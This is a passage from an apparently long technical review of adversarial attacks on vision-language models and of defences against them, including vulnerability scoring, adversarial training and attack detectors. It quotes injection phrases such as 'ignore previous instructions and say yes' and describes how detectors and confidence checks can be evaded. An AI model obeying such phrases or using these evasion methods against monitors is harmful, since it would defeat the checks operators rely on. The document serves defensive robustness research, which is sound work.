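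One of their main measurements is how highly the model ranks "coconut" as the next word after "A", out of a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. The rank was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, in both clean and attacked versions, which suggests that the calculation left out the image. A working VLM should give different probabilities to the words after "A" for a picture of a truck than for a picture of a bird, and that should change the rank of "coconut" at least slightly. They instead interpret the identical ranks as a constant of the architecture.

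The rank is also incompatible with the observation that prompted the study, that the attack drives the loss on the target caption to near zero. This loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the caption's three tokens ("A", "coconut" and the period). A word ranked 3,488th can't have a probability above 1/3,488, so "coconut" adds at least ln 3,488 ≈ 8.16 to the sum. Even if the other two tokens were certain, the average would be at least 2.7. Either one of the two measurements is wrong or they come from different calculations.

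Another problem is that an image counts as resistant if the first stage failed, and that stage attacks only the encoder. The first stage succeeded on 47 images, and the model then wrote "coconut" for 38 of them (81%). Only the other nine clearly show the language model ignoring a corrupted encoder. This points toward the encoder, although a full comparison would need the number of resistant images for which the model also wrote "coconut".

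The most persuasive evidence for the language model's role comes from tracking the rank of "coconut" from layer to layer. When the image entered the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up by an average of 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was up 3,754 places for susceptible images and down 1,580 for resistant ones. The language model may well be suppressing some of the attack's effect on resistant images. But the shift on entry was already 58% larger for susceptible images, which is hard to describe as equal corruption, and the figures for resistant images come from a sample of 50. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational.

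They also trained a linear classifier on the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. It separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUROC of 0.630 on clean images, which is better than chance, so the clean embedding probably contains some information about vulnerability. On attacked images the AUROC was 0.858, but they warn that this result may be partly circular because they defined the groups using a loss computed from the same vectors.

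### Why the two studies may disagree

| | Triaging study | Arokiaraj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One for all images | One per image |
| Attacker's access | Surrogates only | Full access to the target |
| Target models | Six VLMs | One VLM |
| Images | Road accident monitoring | 200 everyday photographs |
| Measure of vulnerability | Success of the attack | Loss on the vision encoder |
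| Measure of the score | ASR in the top-ranked 1% | Correlation over all images |

The type of perturbation is probably the most important difference. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), a study of image classifiers, found that universal perturbations contain recognizable features. The network responds to those features, and the picture underneath acts almost like noise. A per-image perturbation has few features by itself and works by interacting with the picture. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP. Their universal perturbations looked like buildings mixed with nonsense text, and the attacks worked better when these patterns were clearer.

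If this also holds for VLMs, a universal attack succeeds when its fixed pattern overrides the picture's content, and simple statistics such as contrast could plausibly predict when that happens. A per-image attack adjusts to each picture over hundreds of steps, so it can find weaknesses that no simple statistic describes. Running both kinds of attack on the same images and models would test this explanation directly.

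The two studies also judge a score differently, and a weak correlation can produce a large gain among the highest-ranked images. Suppose that vulnerability and the score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, about the strongest that Arokiaraj and colleagues found. If an attack works on 19% of all images, the same share as their susceptible group, it would work on about 47% of the top 1%. If it works on 40% of all images, it would work on about 72% of the top 1%, close to the lower end of the range in the triaging study. Reaching 97% from that 40% would take a correlation of about 0.65, so the difference in how the studies judge a score can explain only part of their disagreement.

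Sample size explains less, because with 200 images a true correlation could easily differ from the measured one by 0.14. The result is therefore compatible with weak effects but not with a strong protective effect of OTI. The small sample matters more at the extremes, since the top 1% of 200 images is two images.

Finally, the definition of success can change which images appear easy to attack. In the experiment by Liu and Lao, three of the four models changed their answers almost every time, whichever of the seven pictures they were given, so a vulnerability score would have had little to predict. When a judge model counted only substantial changes, a photograph of a dog was the easiest picture to disrupt (52.4% of pairs) and a chat screenshot was the hardest (33.3%). But inserting the attacker's content was easiest with a scanned bill, which had 13 successes in 945 pairs compared with 8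 for the dog.

The phrase also mattered. "Tell me your card number" produced nine of the 19 stronger hits, usually on the bill, while "ignore previous instructions and say yes" produced no hits. These counts are small, but they suggest that vulnerability depends partly on how well the attacker's message fits the picture. For example, "no accident" is a natural answer to a question about a road, but a "coconut" caption fits almost no picture in COCO.

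### Text written into the image

Neither of the two main studies covers attacks that use visible writing. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) studied these attacks in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* and found that the model's confidence on the clean image helps predict their success.

Wang and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that labels a picture by comparing it with the text of each possible label. They took 30,940 ImageNet photographs that the model labeled correctly and wrote single words on them in yellow, chosen from 579 labels. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's top label. Attacks succeeded less often when the model had given the correct label a higher probability on the clean photograph. This held for strong, moderate and weak attack words. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the pattern, because the model had labeled every clean photograph correctly.

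An operator doesn't know the correct label of a live image but can use the probability of the model's top answer, which equals the probability of the correct label whenever the model is right. This is straightforward for a model that chooses from a list of answers, but a VLM that writes a paragraph has no single equivalent probability, and the result may not apply to such a model.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the word's embedding was already similar to the photograph's. For example, the name of a type of butterfly worked on a photograph of a dragonfly. Wang and colleagues used this in a test with 579 photographs and 579 words, in which the attacker could use each word only once. Giving each photograph the most similar word still available worked far better than assigning words at random.

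Assigning words first to the photographs that the model was most confident about made no measurable difference. This isn't evidence against confidence as a vulnerability score, because the attacker still had to attack every photograph and confidence affected only which word each one received.

The same test on InstructBLIP, a VLM that answers in text, asked it to choose between the correct label and the word on the picture. Random words reduced its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and similar words from 63% to 39%. A score computed from the clean picture alone can't predict this difference. In a picture of a highway crash, for example, a banner reading "road works" would probably be more misleading than one reading "pizza".

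### Scoring an image that may already be altered

Another problem with scoring live frames is that an attacker may already have altered them. *AdvSmo* (2022) compared five black-box attacks on image classifiers. All five changed the texture of the images, and the attacks that changed it most tended to be the most successful.

A rough calculation, not an experiment, shows what this could do to a texture score. A horizontal Sobel filter adds three pixels on the right and subtracts three on the left, counting the middle pixel on each side twice. On a flat patch of night sky, the result is 0. If an attacker randomly moves each pixel up or down by 16, the average size of the result rises to 44. At a sharp edge where the clean result is 200, the same noise can raise or lower it by at most 128. These changes cancel out on average, so the average stays at 200.

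Noise of this kind therefore raises the scores of flat, low-texture frames much more than those of detailed ones. Under OTI, low texture means high vulnerability, so an attacked night frame would look safer, and an operator who checks the lowest scores might skip it. If more texture makes frames more vulnerable, as the results on Qwen suggest, the operator would check the highest scores, and the same noise would make the frame more likely to be checked. But real perturbations aren't random, and an attack that smooths texture could lower the score.

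Pestana and colleagues' texture classifier lost little accuracy on attacked images, but the attacks could change pixel values by only about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Many attacks on VLMs allow changes of 12 or 16 steps.

Confidence is more exposed to manipulation than texture, because the attack acts directly on the model's answer. A successful targeted attack can make the model very confident in the wrong answer, and a rule that checks only low-confidence answers would then let the frame through unchecked.

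An operator could avoid both problems by scoring clean archive frames and applying the results to live frames from the same camera at the same time of day. This would work if vulnerability depends mainly on lasting conditions such as lighting and viewpoint. That is plausible because simple statistics have worked on road footage, but a frame showing a crash may look quite different from the archive frames used to score it.

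## Using vulnerability scores to direct robustness work

Before any attack arrives, an operator can use vulnerability scores to help decide which images to train on, which parts of a model to harden and which images to test. The scores would probably save the most compute in training, because adversarial training requires so much of it.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training searches for the model weights θ that minimize

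average over images of [the largest loss(F_θ(x + δ), y) for any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε],

where y is the correct answer. Finding the largest loss means attacking the image. The attack also has to be rebuilt each time training returns to that image, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work.

Most adversarial training uses the multi-step PGD attack, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With 10 steps per image and one more pair of passes to update the weights, an image takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training. For 50,000 images and 100 rounds, that means 55 million pairs of passes instead of 5 million. If training attacked only 40% of the images and used the rest unaltered, the total would be 25 million.

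### Which images to attack

Raina and Gales tried this on CIFAR-10 with the predictor they had trained to recognize vulnerable images. After ordinary training, they trained a wide ResNet further on attacked images, varying the share of images they attacked. They ranked the images at random, by the network's own uncertainty, and by the predictor, which had no access to this network. The predictor's ranking produced the most robust network at every share. They report that attacking only the top 40% gave "competitive robustness gains".

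They measured robustness by how often PGD with ε = 0.03 (about 8 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale) changed the network's answers on test images. They tested only one network with one attack, and they don't say which attack they used for training. They plot the results without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The experiment doesn't show that the method saves computation either. Raina and Gales took the training images from the 10,000 they had used to build the predictor, so they had already attacked each one on three other classifiers. An operator would save computation only by using a finished predictor to rank new images.

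Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, recommend the opposite, training on the least vulnerable images. They score each image by the size of its loss gradient, averaged over one ordinary training run. They then adversarially train a network from scratch on only the lowest-scoring images. The table shows accuracy under a PGD attack when they kept 40% of the images.

| Dataset | Least vulnerable 40% | Random 40% |
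|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.50% | 42.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.52% | 19.15% |
| ImageNet-100 | 51.66% | 52.76% |

Ramesh and colleagues argue that high-scoring images are often atypical or mislabeled. To fit them, a network has to bend its decision boundary, which can bring the boundary closer to typical images.

Each study compared its selection method with random selection, but neither tested the other's method. The difference in training may explain why their results disagree. Raina and Gales' network had already learned the classes from clean images, so the attacked images only had to adjust its decision boundary. Ramesh and colleagues trained from scratch, so the selected images also had to teach the network what each class looks like, and typical images are better for that. An operator fine-tuning an existing model is closer to Raina and Gales' setup, but nobody has tested this explanation.

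### Weighting images instead of selecting them

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which trains on every image but gives more weight to those near the decision boundary. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps κ that the image withstands, up to a maximum of K. Before rescaling, the weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

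where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1 and λ shifts the cutoff. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that withstands three steps gets a weight of 0.98, and one that withstands seven gets 0.02.

GAIRAT has to attack every image to count the steps, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the attacks. It is meant to make better use of the network's limited capacity. Networks that can fit every clean training image still make errors on attacked ones after 100 rounds of training, so GAIRAT concentrates on the images that are easiest to attack.

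It seemed to work very well until Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed the attack. They multiplied the network's output scores by 10 before computing the loss that PGD maximizes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with ε = 0.031.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
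| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps, scores × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts, scores × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the fair comparison is between the lowest figure in each column. By that comparison, GAIRAT trails by almost 3 points, although it leads by 7 points under the first attack.

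Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT's weighting obscures the loss gradient that PGD follows, so PGD misses perturbations that would succeed. Multiplying the network's label scores by 10 strengthens the gradient without changing which label scores highest, so the resulting perturbations also fool the unmodified network. Running ordinary PGD for longer doesn't reveal the problem, since even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

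*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found a larger gap with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. A ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT kept 32.57% accuracy, compared with 48.57% for one trained with standard adversarial training. On a larger network the gap was under 2 points. GAIRAT had given about four fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2, so the network had learned little from most of its data.

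Gao and colleagues also found that the 10,000 most vulnerable images under PGD differed from those under another attack, Carlini-Wagner. This can be consistent with the strong correlations that Raina and Gales found between attacks, because strongly correlated scores can still disagree about which images are most vulnerable. If both scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.85, about 30% of the top fifth under one attack will fall outside the top fifth under the other. Gao and colleagues also studied adversarially trained networks, and their plots suggest even less overlap.

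Concentrating on vulnerable images can make an evaluation misleading when the same attack is used to choose the images, train the model and test it. The test then measures little more than the model's improvement against that attack on those images. Raina and Gales tested robustness only with PGD, as did Ramesh and colleagues, so both sets of results are open to this objection.

Gao and colleagues propose a safer version of weighting that gives every image some minimum influence. It beat standard adversarial training by almost 2 points under PGD, but the two were nearly equal under AutoAttack (48.60% and 48.57%).

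### Robust vision encoders

Adversarial training of a complete VLM from scratch is impractical because of the computation and data it needs, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Developers usually fine-tune only the vision encoder, often CLIP's, and substitute it for the original encoder in a model such as LLaVA. One widely used method, FARE, minimizes

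‖original encoder(x) − tuned encoder(x + δ)‖²,

which keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the original embedding of the clean one. The language model can then use the new encoder without retraining. TeCoA, an older method, instead trains the encoder to match attacked images with the text of their correct labels.

Fine-tuning makes encoders much more robust but less accurate on clean images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) compares several methods on image classification, with results averaged over 15 datasets at ε = 1/255. PMG-AFT is a variant of TeCoA that also keeps predictions close to the original model's, and CAW is the method the paper proposes.

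| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.77% | 0.09% |
| FARE | 60.39% | 20.30% |
| TeCoA | 44.15% | 27.23% |
| PMG-AFT | 47.28% | 31.55% |
| CAW | 53.75% | 33.51% |

For a highway agency that is rarely attacked, losing 11 points of clean accuracy could cause more missed crashes than the attacks would. FARE loses only about 4 points but is the least robust of the four tuned encoders. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes a newer method that trains on web images and their captions. It reached 56.07% on clean images and 33.62% under AutoAttack, but these results come from a different CLIP model and 14 datasets, so they don't show that it is better than CAW.

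A perturbation of 1/255 is also much smaller than the 12/255 or 16/255 used in many attacks on VLMs. CAW's accuracy under PGD was 34.91% at 1/255 but 19.53% when averaged over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, which implies an average of about 12% at 2/255 and 4/255.

The pattern is similar in models that write captions and answer questions. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the ordinary CLIP encoder gave the best results on clean images but scored close to zero under attack. An encoder trained adversarially on images alone performed much worse on clean images and was still less robust than FARE. Encoders trained adversarially on large collections of images and text did better. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) puts existing large robust encoders into a VLM, so an operator can benefit from adversarial training that others have already done.

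Of published VLM work, CAW seems to come closest to choosing training images by vulnerability. It multiplies one term of the training loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label on the attacked image, so images that the attack is more likely to fool count more. Adding this term raised accuracy under attack from 30.39% to 33.64% and clean accuracy from 45.58% to 51.50%. But the term also pulls the model's predictions toward those of the original CLIP, and Naghavian and Tavassolipour don't test it without the weights, so the weighting may have contributed little to these gains.

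CAW also attacks every training image. A round of CAW training took 842 seconds, compared with 512 for TeCoA. No published VLM study appears to have attacked only a selected subset. Doing so would save less here than in the earlier example, because CAW uses only two PGD steps per image. Attacking 40% of the images would cut the average from three double passes per image to 1.8, a 40% saving before counting the computation needed for the scores.

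### Which parts of a model to harden

Developers can also calculate scores for parts of a model. The middle layers of ordinary vision encoders look especially vulnerable. A universal perturbation that targets only these layers' value vectors, which carry content through the attention mechanism, can work on several VLMs that share an encoder but have different language models.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, studied the matrices inside a VLM's layers, which stretch vectors in some directions and almost erase them in others. They found that attacks tend to push the model's internal vectors toward the nearly erased directions, so information about the image is lost. An attack designed to do this was stronger than six existing attacks on all three VLMs they tested.

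The advantage was largest on Qwen2.5-VL, which has the highest proportion of such directions, and smallest on Gemma 3, which has the lowest. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used only 100 images per setting. They suggest controlling these directions as a defense but don't test this.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) estimated how much each attention head in the first layer contributed to the robustness of an encoder adversarially fine-tuned with FARE. An attention head is a unit that controls which areas of the image the model draws on. The heads that contributed most concentrated on blank white areas, while those that slightly reduced robustness spread their attention over meaningful content, as ordinary CLIP does. This suggests that some robustness comes from ignoring parts of the picture, which could help explain the loss of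 clean accuracy. The finding doesn't show that hardening the first layer alone would be enough, because the heads that contribute most to a robust encoder's robustness aren't necessarily the weak points of an ordinary encoder.

An operator can also score whole models before deciding which one to harden. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho) estimates how resistant a VLM is to jailbreaks without attacking it. The method generates variations of an image, gives them to the model with a set of prompts, and measures how confidently a classifier judges the answers to be harmless. Its ranking of three open VLMs was consistent with the results of actual attacks, and it took up to 30 times less computation than the attacks.

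Li and colleagues also prove that, under the assumptions of their theorem, perturbations smaller than the score can't make the model's answers toxic. This guarantee covers only small perturbations, because the score measures a perturbation's total length and can't exceed about 1.25. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, changes each color value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

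### When defenses share weaknesses

Hardened encoders can share weak points. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, put four encoders into the same LLaVA model, built attacks on each and tested them on all four. They used ε = 4/255 and only questions that every version answered correctly without an attack. SimCLIP is another encoder fine-tuned similarly to FARE.

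| Attack built on | Success on CLIP | Success on FARE | Success on TeCoA | Success on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

All three robust encoders are much harder to attack directly than CLIP, and attacks built on CLIP almost never work on them. But attacks built on FARE succeed against SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, almost as often as attacks built on SimCLIP itself. Keeping a robust encoder secret may therefore give little protection if a similar one is public.

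The problem was much worse for purifiers, which are meant to remove perturbations from an image before the model receives it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight of them in front of an image classifier. PGD attacks built without regard to the purifiers succeeded 16.5% of the time on average. Attacks built through a ninth purifier succeeded 79.5% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the eight being tested.

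Ordinary CLIP and the robust encoders were sensitive to different areas of an image, so a ranking based on CLIP vulnerability scores may no longer be accurate after hardening. An operator should recalculate the scores on the hardened model, or at least on a public encoder from the same family.

### Choosing test images

A test set needs both high-scoring images, to estimate how the model performs where it is weakest, and random images, to estimate how it performs on average.

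Suppose an operator has 10,000 archive frames of crashes, all of which the model describes correctly without an attack. The operator attacks 500 random frames and the 500 with the highest vulnerability scores. The attack hides the crash in 100 of the random frames (20%) and 350 of the high-scoring ones (70%). Pooling the two samples would give 45%, which is not the attack's success rate on either the whole archive or the high-scoring frames. The high-scoring frames are 5% of the archive, so they account for 3.5 of the 20 percentage points in the archive's estimated success rate.

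Comparing the high-scoring frames with the random ones also tests the score. If the attack had succeeded on 20% of both groups, the score would be useless for this model and attack. That is a real possibility, given the conflicting evidence on whether such scores work for VLMs. Random frames can also reveal weaknesses that the score misses.

Even the 70% isn't a true worst case, because a different attack might succeed more often or work best on other frames. Given the experience with GAIRAT, the test should include at least one attack that wasn't used in the scoring or training.

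The operator can measure the effect of hardening by testing the same random frames as before, along with two high-scoring groups, one ranked by scores on the original model and the other by scores on the hardened model. If attack success falls on the first group but stays high on the second, training has moved the weakness to different frames. None of the test frames should come from the training set, and frames from other cameras would be a stricter test than new frames from the same cameras.

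Random sampling works poorly when the important events are rare. If one frame in 10,000 shows a crash, 500 random frames will probably contain none, and the average will reflect only quiet roads. The operator should sample crash frames and quiet frames separately, because an attacker could target either kind.

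## Detecting attacked images from the image and its embedding

Hardening a model lowers the share of attacks that succeed, and an attack detector can stop some of those that would still get through. A detector can work from the pixels, the model's answer or the image's embedding. None of these requires access to the language model's internal state, so an operator can add such a detector without modifying the VLM. Most of the studies report AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50%.

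### Pixel statistics

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers and pass them to a small classifier.

| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | How the image divides into coarse, medium and fine detail |
| Gradient | 39 | How strong the brightness changes are, and how many run in each of 36 directions |
| Edge and texture | 2 | How much of the image consists of edges, and how strongly it responds to striped filters |
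| Distribution shift | 1 | How far the image's statistics are from those of a clean reference set |

Pestana and colleagues used similar statistics to predict which clean photographs were vulnerable. Yang and colleagues instead look for traces that an attack has left, such as fine detail that a camera would rarely produce. Their three classifiers, each with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, were 97.80% to 99.85% accurate when trained and tested on images from the same attack.

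The cross-attack tests are more informative. AUROC stayed at about 99% on average, but accuracy sometimes fell sharply. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested it on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attacked photographs. Its AUROC was 99.19%, but its accuracy was 86.17%. The network still gave nearly all attacked images higher scores than clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from the first attack did not suit the second. An operator could avoid this problem by setting the threshold using only clean images, for instance so that it flags 1% of them.

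The detector was also tested on image jailbreaks, using 500 clean ImageNet photographs and 500 attacked versions at each of four noise limits. Accuracy was 86.82% at 16/255, 92.41% at 32/255, 94.83% at 64/255 and 98.20% with no limit. Stronger noise is easier to detect, so an attacker has a reason to use as little as possible. If the errors at 16/255 fell equally on clean and attacked images, the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean ones.

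It's unclear whether the jailbreaks were new to the detector. The paper calls the classifier "pre-trained", but also says that the jailbreak images were split into training and test sets, which would be unnecessary if the classifier had been trained only on other attacks.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean images from attacked ones, but the proof only covers a boundary between one clean image and its own attacked version. Such a boundary exists whenever the two images' statistics differ at all, and the proof doesn't show that a single boundary works for every image. The evidence for the detector is therefore entirely experimental, and the main experiments don't include an attacker who tries to keep the 51 numbers normal.

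Like any check on pixels alone, FeatureLens would probably miss a written instruction and might flag harmless but noisy night footage.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

Pixel statistics can't show whether the model has misread the image. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way to check this. The VLM describes the image, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion draws a new picture from the description. A CLIP encoder then turns both pictures into vectors, and the detector flags the input if the vectors are too dissimilar. If an attack makes the VLM describe a panda as a dog, the generator will draw a dog, which CLIP can easily tell from a panda.

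With the VLM BLIP-2 and one of the CLIP encoders, the similarity averaged 0.712 for clean images and 0.439 for images attacked through a surrogate. But the groups overlapped a lot, with clean images scoring as low as 0.151 and attacked ones as high as 0.827. At the threshold Fares and colleagues chose, the detector caught 88.2% of the attacked images and flagged 11.9% of the clean ones. On another VLM, MiniGPT-4, its accuracy was only 63% to 66%.

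The method failed badly when the attacker had used the checking encoder as a surrogate. On the VLM UniDiffuser, attacked images then had a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and the detector caught 36.8% of the attacks while flagging 63.6% of the clean images. The attack had moved the image's embedding toward the content the attacker wanted, so a picture generated from the resulting false caption would score as similar under that encoder. Averaging over five encoders largely solved the problem. The detector then caught 87% of the attacks and flagged 13% of the clean images.

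An attacker who knew all of MirrorCheck's encoders reduced its accuracy to between 55% and 75%, depending on how many encoders it used. Every figure in that test is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests that the test used very few images. A later version picks its generator and encoders at random to make them harder for an attacker to predict.

Checking one image took about 15 seconds: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the new picture and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues call this a worst case, but at that speed a camera sending one frame per second would need 15 such machines. The highway operator's system would also have to request a separate caption, because a generator can't draw the answer "no" to "Has there been a collision?" A false caption such as "cars on a highway" might also produce a picture quite similar to a frame showing a crash.

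*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) points out that developers of VLM detectors, including MirrorCheck, often didn't test them on the latest attacks.

### Confidence and distance from clean images

Two older kinds of detector need far less computation, so a new detector should do better than both. The first uses the model's confidence. A CLIP model working as a classifier takes the image's scaled similarities z to the label texts, such as "a photo of a ship", and converts them into probabilities:

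pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The model's confidence is the largest probability it outputs. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary may leave this confidence unusually low, while one that goes further may make it unusually high.

The second kind of detector measures how far an image's embedding is from those of clean images. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoDetect* that clean embeddings in CLIP and similar models vary mostly along a few directions. An attack tends to push an embedding out of the region that clean images occupy.

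They compared four ways to measure this. The k-nearest-neighbor score is the average distance from an image's embedding to the 10 closest embeddings in a batch of clean images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the average clean embedding, giving more weight to directions in which clean images vary little. Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how densely clean embeddings surround it. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly the number of neighbors grows as the search radius increases.

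On one CLIP model, the nearest-neighbor score detected attacks limited to 8/255 with an AUROC of at least 99.65% on five datasets. It did much worse on ALBEF, which has an additional encoder that merges the image and text embeddings. When the attack targeted the merged embedding, the AUROC on ImageNet fell to 51.92%, close to chance. To catch 95% of these attacks, the detector would have had to flag 93.61% of the clean images.

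The nearest-neighbor score uses only the image encoder's output, which this attack apparently didn't have to change much. Mahalanobis distance still reached 81.41%, so the attack did leave some trace. A VLM that answers in text passes the image embedding through many more layers, so an attack on its final answer might be similarly hard to detect from the embedding alone.

### Comparing an image with a bank of prompts

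CLIP can also compare an image with texts unrelated to the classifier's labels. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use ten phrases about image damage, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They combine the ten similarities into one score, with weights computed from 200 clean images. This takes 9.1 milliseconds per image.

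The AUROC was 83% to 99.8% for five attacks that add noise-like patterns, but only 63% to 86% for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which change an image mainly along its existing edges and so look less like noise. Detection also depended on how the phrases were worded, since "An image with noise" worked well enough to use but "A noisy image" was useless against every attack. Krakover and colleagues chose phrases that separated clean images from attacked ones, so the method benefited somewhat, though indirectly, from known attacks.

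*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead uses 70 prompts about ordinary things, in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. An attack that makes CLIP mistake a ship for a truck will probably also change the image's similarity to many other prompts, so that its similarities differ from those of a real truck image.

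For an image x, the detector computes s(x), a list of 70 similarities. It then summarizes this list and some related measurements in 43 features, called a response profile.

| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 28 | The total, average, spread and maximum of the similarities in each category |
| Balance | 2 | How evenly the total is divided among categories, and the gap between the top two |
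| Prompt graph | 5 | How much the similarities differ between prompts with related meanings |
| Smoothing | 3 | How the similarities change after partial averaging over related prompts |
| Clean reference | 2 | How unusual the similarities in the top two categories are compared with clean images |
| Stability | 2 | How much the embedding and the similarities change under weak transformations |
| Embedding length | 1 | The length of the image's vector |

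The graph links each prompt to those with the most similar text embeddings. Its main feature is

E(x) = sum over linked pairs of Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Suppose that a car prompt and a truck prompt have a link of strength 1 and similarities of 0.28 and 0.26. The pair adds 0.0004 to E. If an attack raises the truck similarity to 0.38, the pair adds 0.01, which is 25 times as much. Smoothing uses the same links. At each step, a prompt keeps 85% of its own similarity and takes the other 15% from the average of its neighbors.

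The stability features come from three copies of the image, each altered slightly, for example by a small shift, a mild blur or a contrast adjustment. The detector measures how similar each copy's embedding is to the original's, and how much the list of 70 similarities changes. An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact arrangement of pixels, so even a small shift can weaken it, while the same shift should have little effect on a clean picture of a ship.

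The differences between profiles can be subtle. For one picture of a ship, the balance feature (entropy) was 1.923, close to the ln 7 ≈ 1.946 that seven equal categories would give. The largest category's share of the total was about one percentage point above the second-largest.

The 43 features also contain less information than their number suggests. As Vashagh and Razavi-Far define them, one of the graph features always equals 2E/70, and the embedding length is always 1 because they measure it after scaling the vector to length 1.

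The detector rescales the features using averages from clean images and passes them to a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which outputs the detection score. Only this small network needs training on attacked images, while the CLIP model stays unchanged.

### Known and unseen attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector with three CLIP models on three collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). They used PGD, AutoAttack and three other attacks. MI-FGSM is similar to PGD but adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one. Carlini-Wagner searches for a small change that produces a clearly wrong label. Flow moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colors.

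They first trained a separate detector for each attack, then tested the detector trained only on PGD on the other four attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the nine combinations of dataset and CLIP model.

| Attack | Detector trained on this attack | Detector trained only on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.65–98.97% | – |
| MI-FGSM | 94.65–99.95% | 92.39–99.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.68–99.95% | 90.35–98.71% |
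| Flow | 99.17–99.93% | 90.13–96.60% |
| AutoAttack | 91.04–99.87% | 92.20–99.81% |

The detector trained on PGD learned something more general than the traces of that attack. But MI-FGSM is closely related to PGD, and on Tiny-ImageNet the researchers replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simpler 20-step attack, so Flow is the best test of how the detector handles an unfamiliar attack. The average AUROC on Flow was 99.6% with a detector trained on Flow and 92.8% with the one trained on PGD.

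The confidence baseline needs no attacked images for training, so the fairest comparison is with the detector trained only on PGD. The values below are averages of the published results for the four other attacks.

| Dataset | Response profile | Confidence | Cases where confidence did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 88.0% | 2 of 12 |
| STL-10 | 94.0% | 75.7% | 0 of 12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.6% | 94.7% | 8 of 12 |

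On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence did better than the response-profile detector in most cases, including 6 of the 15 where the detector had trained on the same attack it was tested on. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 labels, while the other two datasets have 10 each. Clean images may therefore get lower confidence there, which would make an attack that produces very high confidence stand out. This explanation is only a guess, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't specify whether their baseline treats high or low confidence as suspicious.

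However, confidence is much less consistent than the response profile. Its AUROC was 58.27% for Carlini-Wagner with one CLIP model on STL-10 and 68.05% for Flow with another on Tiny-ImageNet, while the response profile's AUROC never fell below 90% in these tests. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has good reason to prefer the response profile, although a detector could also use confidence as an extra feature.

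### What stability costs

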